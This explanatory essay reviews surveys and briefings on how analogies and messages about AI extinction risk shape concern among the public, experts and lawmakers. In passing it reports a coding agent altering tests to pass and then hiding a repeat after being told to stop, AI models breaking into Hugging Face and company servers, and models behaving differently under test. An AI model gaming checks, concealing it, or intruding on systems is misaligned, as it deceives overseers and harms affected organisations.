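In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Placing AI beside two familiar dangers conveys how seriously to take the problem, but it doesn't explain how AI might cause harm. An explanatory analogy, such as the one between the solar system and the atom, would also carry over a mechanism.

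In an earlier survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of American respondents agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the group asked another 1,101 people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
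| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |

Many of the people who commented on priorities objected to the comparison itself. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad", and another that it was unfair to put AI on the same scale as world crises. Several named climate change, which the statement hadn't mentioned. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of people younger than the median age raised other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not planned this age comparison in advance and says it should be confirmed with larger samples.

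Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may take "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, others that it is in roughly the same class, and others only that governments should include it among the risks they work on. A person could reject the first reading and accept the last. Someone who answers "it's not that serious" may still want AI companies to test their models, so disagreeing with the statement doesn't necessarily mean opposing regulation.

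These comments are good evidence that a comparison can start an argument about priorities, but they aren't evidence that it makes people less concerned, as Rethink Priorities points out. Everyone read the same sentence, so we can't tell how many would have agreed with "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on its own. Even that version includes the word "priority", which would invite some people to name a better priority. People may also give the first respectable reason that comes to mind for an opinion they hold on other grounds.

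Taken at face value, the comments suggest that teaching can increase support only so much. About 30 people thought AI would remain under human control, often because it does only what someone has programmed it to do. The "grown, not built" analogy is meant to correct that mistake, and if it did, it might change some of their minds. But roughly 123 people, about four times as many, objected that other problems mattered more. Someone who understands how training can go wrong might still put climate change first. To change that person's mind, a speaker would need to argue that the danger is close or that preparing for it takes a long time.

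Many of these objections also reflected what AI could do in 2023. One respondent couldn't get Siri to reliably take down a text message and concluded that dangerous AI was a long way off. Fewer people could conclude this after AI agents had broken into companies' servers, so the share who answer "not yet" has probably changed more than the share who worry about the climate.

### Separating an analogy from a vivid story

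| Study | What differed between the groups | What it measured | Factor isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like and neutral packets | Verbs, and who does the acting | Opinions about AI | Wording |
| Doomsday packet | No separate comparison: the same people before and after | Opinions about AI | None |
| *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* | Subject of the headlines | Concern | Content, though perhaps mixed with vividness |
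| Wilson | The whole text | Self-reported change in concern and support | None |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | One victim or statistics | Concern | Type of victim |
| Rethink Priorities | No groups | Reasons for disagreeing | None |

None of these studies isolated the effect of an analogy, and none measured comprehension. The message contest by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children did well, also varied the subject. Content has the strongest support as a cause of concern, and human-like wording has the weakest. Support for the effect of a single victim falls in between, and that effect was small.

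The vividness result also complicates any future test of Cotra's analogy. A plain text with the same facts would remove the child, the fortune and the smiling Schemer along with the comparison, so any difference in concern might come from losing a good story. Researchers would also need an equally vivid version without a comparison, such as a story about a company whose AI system behaves well throughout a trial and then starts moving money. If the analogy raised concern more than the plain text but no more than this story, vividness would be the likelier explanation. If people who read the analogy were also better than the story's readers at explaining why a successful trial proves so little, the comparison would have taught them something the story did not.

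## How an audience's knowledge and stakes change the effect

Most experiments so far report an average effect across all participants. An average of zero could mean that an analogy does nothing, or that it alarms newcomers and puts experts off. A small survey from March 2026 suggests that prior knowledge makes a large difference, at least to how worried listeners become.

### An evening at Harvard

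Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent another 35 answering objections from the physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in an anonymous poll before and after the event.

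For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the midpoint of each range.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
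| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing at all.

Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little raised their estimates, and none lowered them. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, the probability of all nine going up would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers. Both went down, which would happen by chance one time in four, and the −4 is about what you would get if each had picked the next range down. So the survey is fairly good evidence that newcomers' estimates rose more than those of people who knew the arguments well, but very weak evidence that experts became less worried.

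Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relation to estimated risk. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates than people who knew more. Earlier persuasion doesn't explain why the people who knew more moved less, since it should have raised their estimates before the talk. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human goals better than earlier designs would have. Newcomers may also have found the talk more convincing because they couldn't see what it left out.

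Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The largest increase, 0.80, was among people who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise as greater clarity, but we would also expect it if people only felt they understood. Nobody had to explain anything, and people's confidence tends to fall when they have to (the illusion of explanatory depth). Those who had heard only a little became surer of a number on which researchers disagree widely. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

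The poll measured concern, confidence and priority. It had no questions about how AI works or why it might be dangerous, so it can't show whether anybody understood the argument better.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event page, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), had already stated that in a conflict a superintelligence "would crush us". The matched answers cover only half of the roughly 180 people who came. The survey had no comparison group, and Soares, whose talk it assessed, co-wrote the paper.

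A less obvious problem is that Kestin and Soares asked the familiarity question only after the event. People who were shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little, while those who were unmoved might have decided that they had heard it all before. That could produce part of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

### Razor crabs

Soares used at least six analogies in one evening, according to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. He opened with mad scientists who breed extremely intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them run Facebook accounts, factories and weapons. He said people might laugh this off, but should get concerned before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then pointed to headlines about language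 models winning those medals.

He also said that AI behaves like an organism, and repeated the book's example of birth control. He used humanity's path from the savannah to nuclear weapons to show how a clever creature can build its own technology from almost nothing. He argued that stopping superintelligence would be easier than stopping nuclear proliferation, because the necessary chips come from a fragile supply chain. He compared the danger to an oncoming train, which people can avoid if they see it.

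But he also gave real examples. A coding agent that has to fix a program so that it passes some tests will sometimes change the tests instead. When told to stop, it apologises profusely, and sometimes does it again but hides it better. A newcomer could learn the basic problem of alignment from this example alone. The audience heard the analogies, the examples and Kestin's objections within an hour, so the poll can't show what the analogies contributed.

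The crab analogy suggests how knowledge might change what a listener takes from an analogy. Goldwater (2021) reviews evidence that experts are more likely than novices to see examples from their field in terms of underlying principles. An expert can reduce the crabs to "a capable system that people bred without understanding it", and may then notice that crabs, unlike language models, haven't learned from billions of pages of human writing. A newcomer doesn't know that this difference matters and may take away only surface details, such as the claws.

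### Experts in AI who don't know the safety arguments

People can know a lot about AI and very little about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For instrumental convergence, the share was 63%. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.)

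People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Respondents rated their own familiarity with the vocabulary, so someone who had worked out for themselves why Russell's coffee machine would disable its off switch could still count as unfamiliar.

Field found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and this view was more common among people who knew the safety literature. Scalable oversight, for example, refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar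 with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, explaining the ideas to AI researchers should change their minds. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about catastrophe read about it, learn the terms and sometimes make it their career. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from a safety fellowship, were both more familiar with the ideas and more worried, so including them would by itself produce some correlation. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at r = −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (r² ≈ 0.05).

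At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well ended up less worried than newcomers. The most likely reason for the difference is who answered, since newcomers who spend an evening on a book about extinction are probably more open to the idea than AI researchers who have never looked into it. A speaker therefore can't infer which way an audience leans from its familiarity with the arguments.

Field also ran a small experiment, which comes closer to testing what explanations do for experts. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated nine statements before and after. Three texts warned about technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. One warning was an excerpt from Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which makes the same point twice. Russell first writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, where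 the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. He then compares this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

A delivery system that controls speed, fuel and the safety of pedestrians (n = 3), but whose score depends only on speed (k = 1), will sacrifice any amount of fuel or safety to arrive a second earlier. An engineer can see this from Russell's first sentence alone, but most other people would get little from that sentence without the Midas story.

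Field's respondents found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but no text significantly changed their opinions. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that they are slow to revise. The groups were also too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.84 standard deviations, which is around three times the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions after the reading. The experiment measured agreement, not learning, and the texts differed in nearly everything, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Russell's analogies.

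### The metaphors people already have

Someone who has never heard of AI risk still has some picture of AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, from monthly samples that matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. They grouped similar answers by computer, then refined the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

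The most common answers were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Tools, search engines, computers and libraries, which all sit idle until someone uses them, made up just under a third of the answers. Comparisons like those that campaigners favour were rare. About 2% of people chose a living thing that grows, such as a plant, and another 2% chose an animal, in one case "a tame wolf", while weapons weren't among the 20.

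Several metaphors were more common in some groups than in others:

| Metaphor | Share of answers | More common among |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 9% | Men; white people; ages 18–37 |
| Robot | 8% | Women and non-binary people |
| Computer | 7% | Men |
| Genie | 4% | Women and non-binary people; people of colour; ages 18–37 |
| Child | 4% | Ages 18–37 |
| Mirror | 4% | Ages 18–37 |
| Teacher | 3% | Men |
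| Friend | 2% | Older people |
| God | 1% | People of colour |

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth, competence and human-likeness. For human-likeness, a language model estimates how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI", compared with "it":

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

Suppose the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 in "___ is a teacher", and gives "it" 0.2. Then A = log 3, which is above zero, so the metaphor counts as human-like. This score measures wording, and someone who writes that AI is like a teacher may only mean that it explains things.

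Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people mentioned teachers, friends and assistants, and fewer mentioned computers and search engines. The mix of metaphors has probably changed again since August 2024.

The metaphors also helped predict how much people trusted AI. Demographics and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and the three scores a further 6%. "God" and "brain" were associated with more trust, and "thief" with less. Women trusted AI less than men did, although their metaphors were more human-like, so picturing AI as a person doesn't necessarily reassure people.

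Cheng and colleagues caution that their data can't show cause and effect. A person might trust a chatbot because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it. Everyone also answered the metaphor question first, which may have affected their later answers. The survey asked about AI as people use it now, and someone could trust a chatbot with a recipe but still fear what companies will build next.

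### When a new analogy meets an old one

A listener's existing metaphor matters because people reason from it. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1982) studied this with electricity, which some people picture as water in pipes and others as a moving crowd. Their interviews and experiments showed that people apply the structure of their analogy to circuits, and that this influences what they infer.

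Suppose an electrician adds a second resistor beside the one already in a circuit, so that current can go through either. Two people given the same description of this change may predict different results because they picture the circuit differently. Someone who pictures a crowd passing through a gate sees that a second gate lets more people through, and correctly expects more current. Someone who pictures water may think of a resistor as an obstruction and wrongly expect two to hold back more current than one.

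AI-risk analogies probably run into the same difficulty. These are guesses about how some of Cheng and colleagues' respondents might react:

- **Search engine.** "AI is grown, not built" contradicts the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers. Unless the speaker deals with that belief, the listener may take "grown" to mean that the database keeps getting bigger.
- **Tool.** Tools don't want anything, so the gorilla comparison sounds like science fiction. The speaker would first have to explain that companies train AI agents to pursue goals.
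- **Child.** The listener accepts "grown" at once, but may conclude that a good upbringing will produce a good adult. Cotra's lion cub is a reply to this person, and would puzzle the one who thinks of a search engine.
- **Genie.** This listener already half knows the point of the Midas story, but may expect to get another wish to put things right.

Nobody seems to have tested these guesses. A researcher could ask people to complete the sentence "AI is like...", randomly give them one of two analogies or a plain explanation, and then test whether they learn more from an analogy that fits their own metaphor. A speaker with a small audience can ask people what they think AI is like before choosing a comparison.

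### Making a distant risk personal

What people have to lose may matter as much as what they know. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a remote risk becomes part of someone's life. Their two experiments used AI as the method, but the subjects were cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, not AI.

Participants described their circumstances, and an AI system wrote the opening of a story about them. In the science experiment's story, they learned that a specialist couldn't see them for 14 months because of cuts to medical training grants. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. Others were randomly assigned to read an expert's story on the same issue or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

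| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

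Closeness, meaning how relevant and imaginable the issue felt, rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but only the satellite story changed policy attitudes much. So a message can make a risk feel closer without much changing what people want done about it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's views on science funding were already more settled than their views on satellites. The news media had covered science funding about 30 times as much in the previous two years, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to it, against 0.7% for satellites. The explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also used different attitude questions, and in the science experiment the expert told a happy story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment.

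It's hard to say which of the two topics AI risk is more like. AI is constantly in the news, and many people have made up their minds about chatbots and jobs. Far fewer have decided whether developers can correct a powerful system, so a message about correcting AI might work more like the one about satellites.

Knowledge mattered here too. Compared with the expert's story, the personalised story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations among people who said they knew little about science funding, but had no effect among the rest. The pattern for satellites was similar but weaker (0.68 against 0.47).

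Participants' comments suggest what can go wrong. The 14-month wait was among the details they most often praised and most often criticised, because it was specific enough to picture and to disbelieve. Other participants became absorbed in their own predicament. About 13% of the substantive criticisms of the science story were that it drew attention away from funding as a public issue, and 17% of those of the satellite story were that it didn't explain how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent one. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups had reacted similarly to job losses.

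These experiments tested motivation, not comprehension. Some people still seem to have learned something, since about a third of the positive comments on the satellite story described discovering how much of ordinary life, such as paying by card, depends on satellites. This can't have come from analogies, because Ashkinaze and colleagues told the writing assistant to use plain, literal language and avoid metaphor. A campaigner who wants a risk to feel close may not need a comparison.

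### Conservatives, liberals and a real incident

Political loyalties affect which warnings people believe. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened.

The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect and found that participants no longer saw the future dangers as far-fetched.

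The incident prompted people to make their own comparisons to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had invited this by acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make AI risk look like fiction. Here the films may have helped, because people heard about a real event first and could then use the films to interpret it. But a listener who thinks of *The Terminator* may also imagine a hostile, conscious machine, and nobody checked whether these participants did.

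Personal stakes also affected which arguments people rejected. The argument that AI is making people dumber was unpersuasive because users didn't believe it was happening to them, although they did worry about children. People responded better to "AI is dehumanizing", especially liberals. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some of the men feared that US rules would bind only the US. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A comparison with nuclear arms treaties might therefore suit them better than one with drug approval, which would remind them of the kind of bureaucracy that conservatives in the groups distrusted.

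Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for them may not need an analogy about extinction.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including the line about people getting dumber, so the groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story. Engagious didn't measure comprehension or compare any analogy with a plain explanation.

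### How many people a proper test needs

Studies that compare audiences need far more participants than studies that compare messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people in each. For d = 0.2, that is 2 × 7.84/0.04 = 392 per group, or 784 altogether. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for d = 0.23, which gives 296, and they aimed for 300.

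Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether an analogy works better on newcomers than on experts. This takes four groups, because each audience needs some people who read the analogy and some who read the plain text. The researcher first works out the analogy's effect in each audience and then subtracts one from the other. Both effects contain random error, so the variance of the result is twice as large, and the number needed per group doubles:

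n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/d².

Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two audiences' effects requires 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 in total. If the effects differ by only 0.1, the total rises to 12,544.

The satellite experiment had too few participants to establish whether the personalised story worked better on people who knew little about the subject. Compared with the expert's story, it changed policy attitudes by 0.68 among those people and 0.47 among the rest. Both effects are clearly above zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the 0.21 gap between them runs from about −0.09 to 0.51, so the story may have worked equally well on both groups. With about 150 people in each combination of message and audience, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.46 or more.

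Studying rarer audiences requires surveying even more people. Only 4% of Cheng and colleagues' respondents compared AI to a child, so a researcher would have to question about 39,000 people to fill two groups of 784 with those who do. Combining children, assistants, teachers and friends into one category of human-like metaphors, which made up 17% of answers, would reduce this to roughly 9,200.

Even a very large study of this kind would leave the cause uncertain. People who know a lot about AI risk also differ from newcomers in age, education, occupation and prior worry, and any of these could change how they respond to an analogy. To isolate the effect of knowledge, a researcher could recruit only newcomers and teach a random half how developers train a model. Everyone would then read either the analogy or the plain text and answer questions on comprehension and concern. If the analogy helped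 the untaught half explain why a company can't simply delete a bad behaviour, but didn't help the taught half, the difference in knowledge would be the reason.

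## Lawmakers and their staff

An experiment comparing how newcomers and experts respond to an analogy needs about 3,000 people, but the British House of Commons has only 650 members. So evidence about lawmakers comes mostly from the people who brief them, who have a stake in the outcome and don't run trials.

Lawmakers have little time to study AI and little help with it. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, writes that an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom focus on constituents' problems. Some members of the House of Lords have none. If a briefer's analogy is misleading, there may be nobody in the office with time to find out. Lawmakers also need an explanation they can repeat, because they have to defend their positions to constituents, colleagues and journalists. A misleading analogy could do more harm with a minister than with a voter,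 because the minister might write the mistake into law.

### ControlAI's briefings

García Martínez's first account covers more than 70 parliamentarians she briefed between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone.

In the first group, 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks like drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!"

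She cites authorities before explaining the risk. If she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", the listener would ask how before knowing enough to follow the answer. So she first shows the listener the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, and explains who some of them are. Then she asks what could be worrying the people who build the technology. By that point, she writes, the listener knows that the explanation matters.

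ControlAI's campaign statement quotes the Center's statement but leaves out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. García Martínez doesn't explain why, but the shorter version avoids the argument about priorities that many of Rethink Priorities' respondents raised.

Leading with famous names can backfire, because some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. This suspicion may be a bigger obstacle in Washington. *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), from the left-leaning news site Raw Story, describes Republicans who trust the technology but distrust the largest AI companies and dismiss their warnings as a money grab. Warnings from company heads didn't persuade Engagious's conservative groups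 either.

The memorable lines come after the names, such as "AI is grown, not built" and the point that companies are developing agents as well as tools. García Martínez writes that a parliamentarian who is asked why they back the campaign can't just answer that some nice people gave a compelling pitch.

Some of what she reports suggests that people learned something. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. The analogy "grown, not built" is meant to teach this point. But she doesn't report whether they could explain it a month later.

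Other misunderstandings are unrelated to how AI works. One parliamentarian said that if a company were building something unacceptably risky, its board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" A comparison with gardening won't change that person's mind. García Martínez asks people who say this whether they think boards always prevent harm.

Several lawmakers brought their own analogy, comparing AI with social media. They all understood the comparison, but only some wanted to act on it. Those lawmakers took it as a reason to plan ahead this time, while others asked how anyone could manage AI when governments hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet.

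### What a signature shows

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met were publicly backing ControlAI's campaign. She treats a public stance as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. The last two are forms of motivation, and whether a signature also shows understanding depends on what the lawmaker signed.

The campaign statement has three short paragraphs. It reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which it calls a danger to national and global security. It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. An MP could sign because they trust the scientists, or because they think governments should keep their promises, without being able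 to say how an AI system might escape control.

García Martínez's history of the campaign gives more reasons for caution. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 people, after which supporters introduced their colleagues and the campaign spread much faster. She also credits the spread of deepfakes, the visible pace of AI progress and emails from constituents. Any of these influences could have led people to sign without understanding more than before.

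In an assessment, lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. If that rate applies to 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a meeting and about 47 signed without one, so an analogy in a briefing can't have persuaded those 47.

The success rate also seems to have risen. About a third of the first 70 people signed, or roughly 23, which leaves 55 signatures for the next 90 meetings, a rate of roughly 60%. The estimate is crude because some people from the early meetings may have signed later. ControlAI's explanations may have improved, but by then lawmakers could also see dozens of colleagues on the list.

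The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited unusually fast. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year, compared with about 45 a year for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. The assessment's writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The assessment compares campaigns rather than messages, so it can't show which explanations worked.

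ControlAI also had no comparison group, García Martínez is an advocate for the policy she asks people to support, and lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. But she looks for actions rather than compliments because, she points out, parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.

The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". Her results refute that prediction, since more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026.

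ControlAI could test its analogies without much extra work. In its next 140 briefings, it could use "grown, not built" in a random half and only the plain explanation in the rest. Each lawmaker or staffer would then write two or three sentences telling a constituent why a company can't simply delete an AI system's bad behaviour. Judges would score these answers without knowing which briefing each person had heard. With 70 people in each half, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations, which would be enough to find a benefit large enough for a briefer to care about, though not a small one.

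Lawmakers can be concerned about AI risk without knowing what to do about it. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do", and she now brings up possible next steps earlier. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's input, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. To decide when a minister may use such a power, and on which machines, lawmakers need to know much more than that the danger is serious.

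### Bridges, medicines and aircraft

García Martínez sets out one of her main talking points as an argument:

- AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
- High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
- Therefore, AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

The premise about standards describes the rules that exist, but the conclusion is about the rules that ought to exist. To close this gap, a speaker has to add that the existing rules are justified for reasons that also apply to AI.

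Her three examples support this to different degrees.

| Example | What the company has to do first | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Prove that it can bear several times the greatest expected load | Poorly: nobody can state the greatest "load" on a system that people use for almost anything |
| Medicine | Test its safety, efficacy and side effects in several phases | Fairly well, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
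| Aircraft | Stress-test every component and obtain a certificate before carrying passengers | Partly: engineers can test a whole model, but not certify its weights one by one |

Engineers can calculate what a bridge will bear because they understand steel and concrete. A drug company may know much less about why a medicine works, and relies on trials to find out what the medicine does. Medicine is therefore the better analogy for an AI system whose developers can't predict its behaviour from its design. A lawmaker who thinks of bridges might ask AI companies for calculations that nobody knows how to do.

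Someone can reject the conclusion by denying that AI is like these sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with electricity and the internet. Governments regulate power stations and appliances, but no agency had to approve electricity itself before people could use it. The essay recommends making society more resilient, and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

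One can also accept the comparison but deny that the existing standards are justified. A critic of drug regulation might say that patients die while they wait for approval, and that AI would be better off without similar delays.

Someone can also accept the whole argument and still oppose what ControlAI now wants. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, who called for a treaty banning superintelligence. It lists aviation and nuclear energy among the technologies that have needed regulation, and favours clear government standards and independent experts who can test and approve the most powerful AI systems. But it opposes a ban, partly because AI might help prevent other catastrophes. The bridge argument doesn't answer this objection, since nobody bans bridges because they might collapse.

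ControlAI's position also depends on the premise that nobody can currently show a superintelligent system to be safe. If that is true, a rule that requires proof of safety works as a ban until somebody can supply the proof. García Martínez believes the premise, but a parliamentarian who has accepted the comparison with bridges hasn't yet heard a reason to believe it.

García Martínez finds that people usually understand the argument, but warns that the conversation can shift to the example's field. An MP who has fought to get a constituent a new cancer drug may have plenty to say about the medicines regulator. García Martínez doesn't mind the detour when there is time, but briefings with parliamentarians last about 45 minutes and usually don't leave room for it.

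The argument may also be more useful for explaining a policy than for winning support for it. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of British respondents already wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

### How a comparison selects a remedy

In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas lists what each of 55 comparisons emphasises to policymakers. A few rows show how much these emphases differ. The remedies in the last column are inferences from Maas's descriptions.

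| AI as | What the comparison emphasises, according to Maas | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Purchasing and product safety rules | Safety testing before sale |
| A weapon | The laws of war, proliferation, the risk of terrorism | Treaties and export controls |
| A critical strategic asset | Geopolitics and races between states | Getting ahead, or agreeing not to race |
| The new electricity | Use in every industry, and who gains from it | Faster adoption, shared gains |
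| A black box | Opacity, loss of human control, poor accountability | Research and disclosure rules |
| A societal pollutant | Damage to the reliability of online information | Limits on what companies release |

Each comparison also hides something. Maas notes that treating AI as a product can leave out risks that arise during development. Rules that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. Calling AI a black box emphasizes how little anyone can see inside it, but can also make people overlook the human decisions behind the system.

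The effect is easiest to see in court, because a judge often has to decide which existing category a new thing belongs to. Section 230, a US law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that if courts compare a chatbot to a search engine, its maker might share some of that protection. If they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker could be liable for the chatbot's false statements. In lawsuits over image generators, artists have called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders reply that a model is more like an art inspector who measures everything and keeps no copies.

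Lawmakers have more freedom than judges, so a comparison binds them less. Maas's evidence about lawmakers comes from history and from experiments on the public, including some that compared crime to a beast or a virus. In the historical cases, descriptions of the injuries strengthened campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but a similar approach has worked less well against "killer robots". None of this evidence measures how legislators respond to different comparisons for AI. Lawmakers may also choose a remedy first and then an analogy that supports it. Social media firms have long insisted that they are technology companies and not media companies, and they probably chose that description for its legal consequences.

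Farrell's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes a bitter dispute in Washington between people who want to slow AI down before it kills everyone and people who want to let innovation proceed freely. Both sides expect AI to become godlike, so a senator who hears only from them may never consider that this forecast could be wrong.

Maas suggests questions to ask of any analogy rather than trying to find the correct one. Which features does it emphasize, and do they matter here? What does it leave out? Which existing institutions would gain authority over AI if people accepted it? A staffer could go through these in ten minutes before a hearing.

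### Scorpions, petrol and uranium

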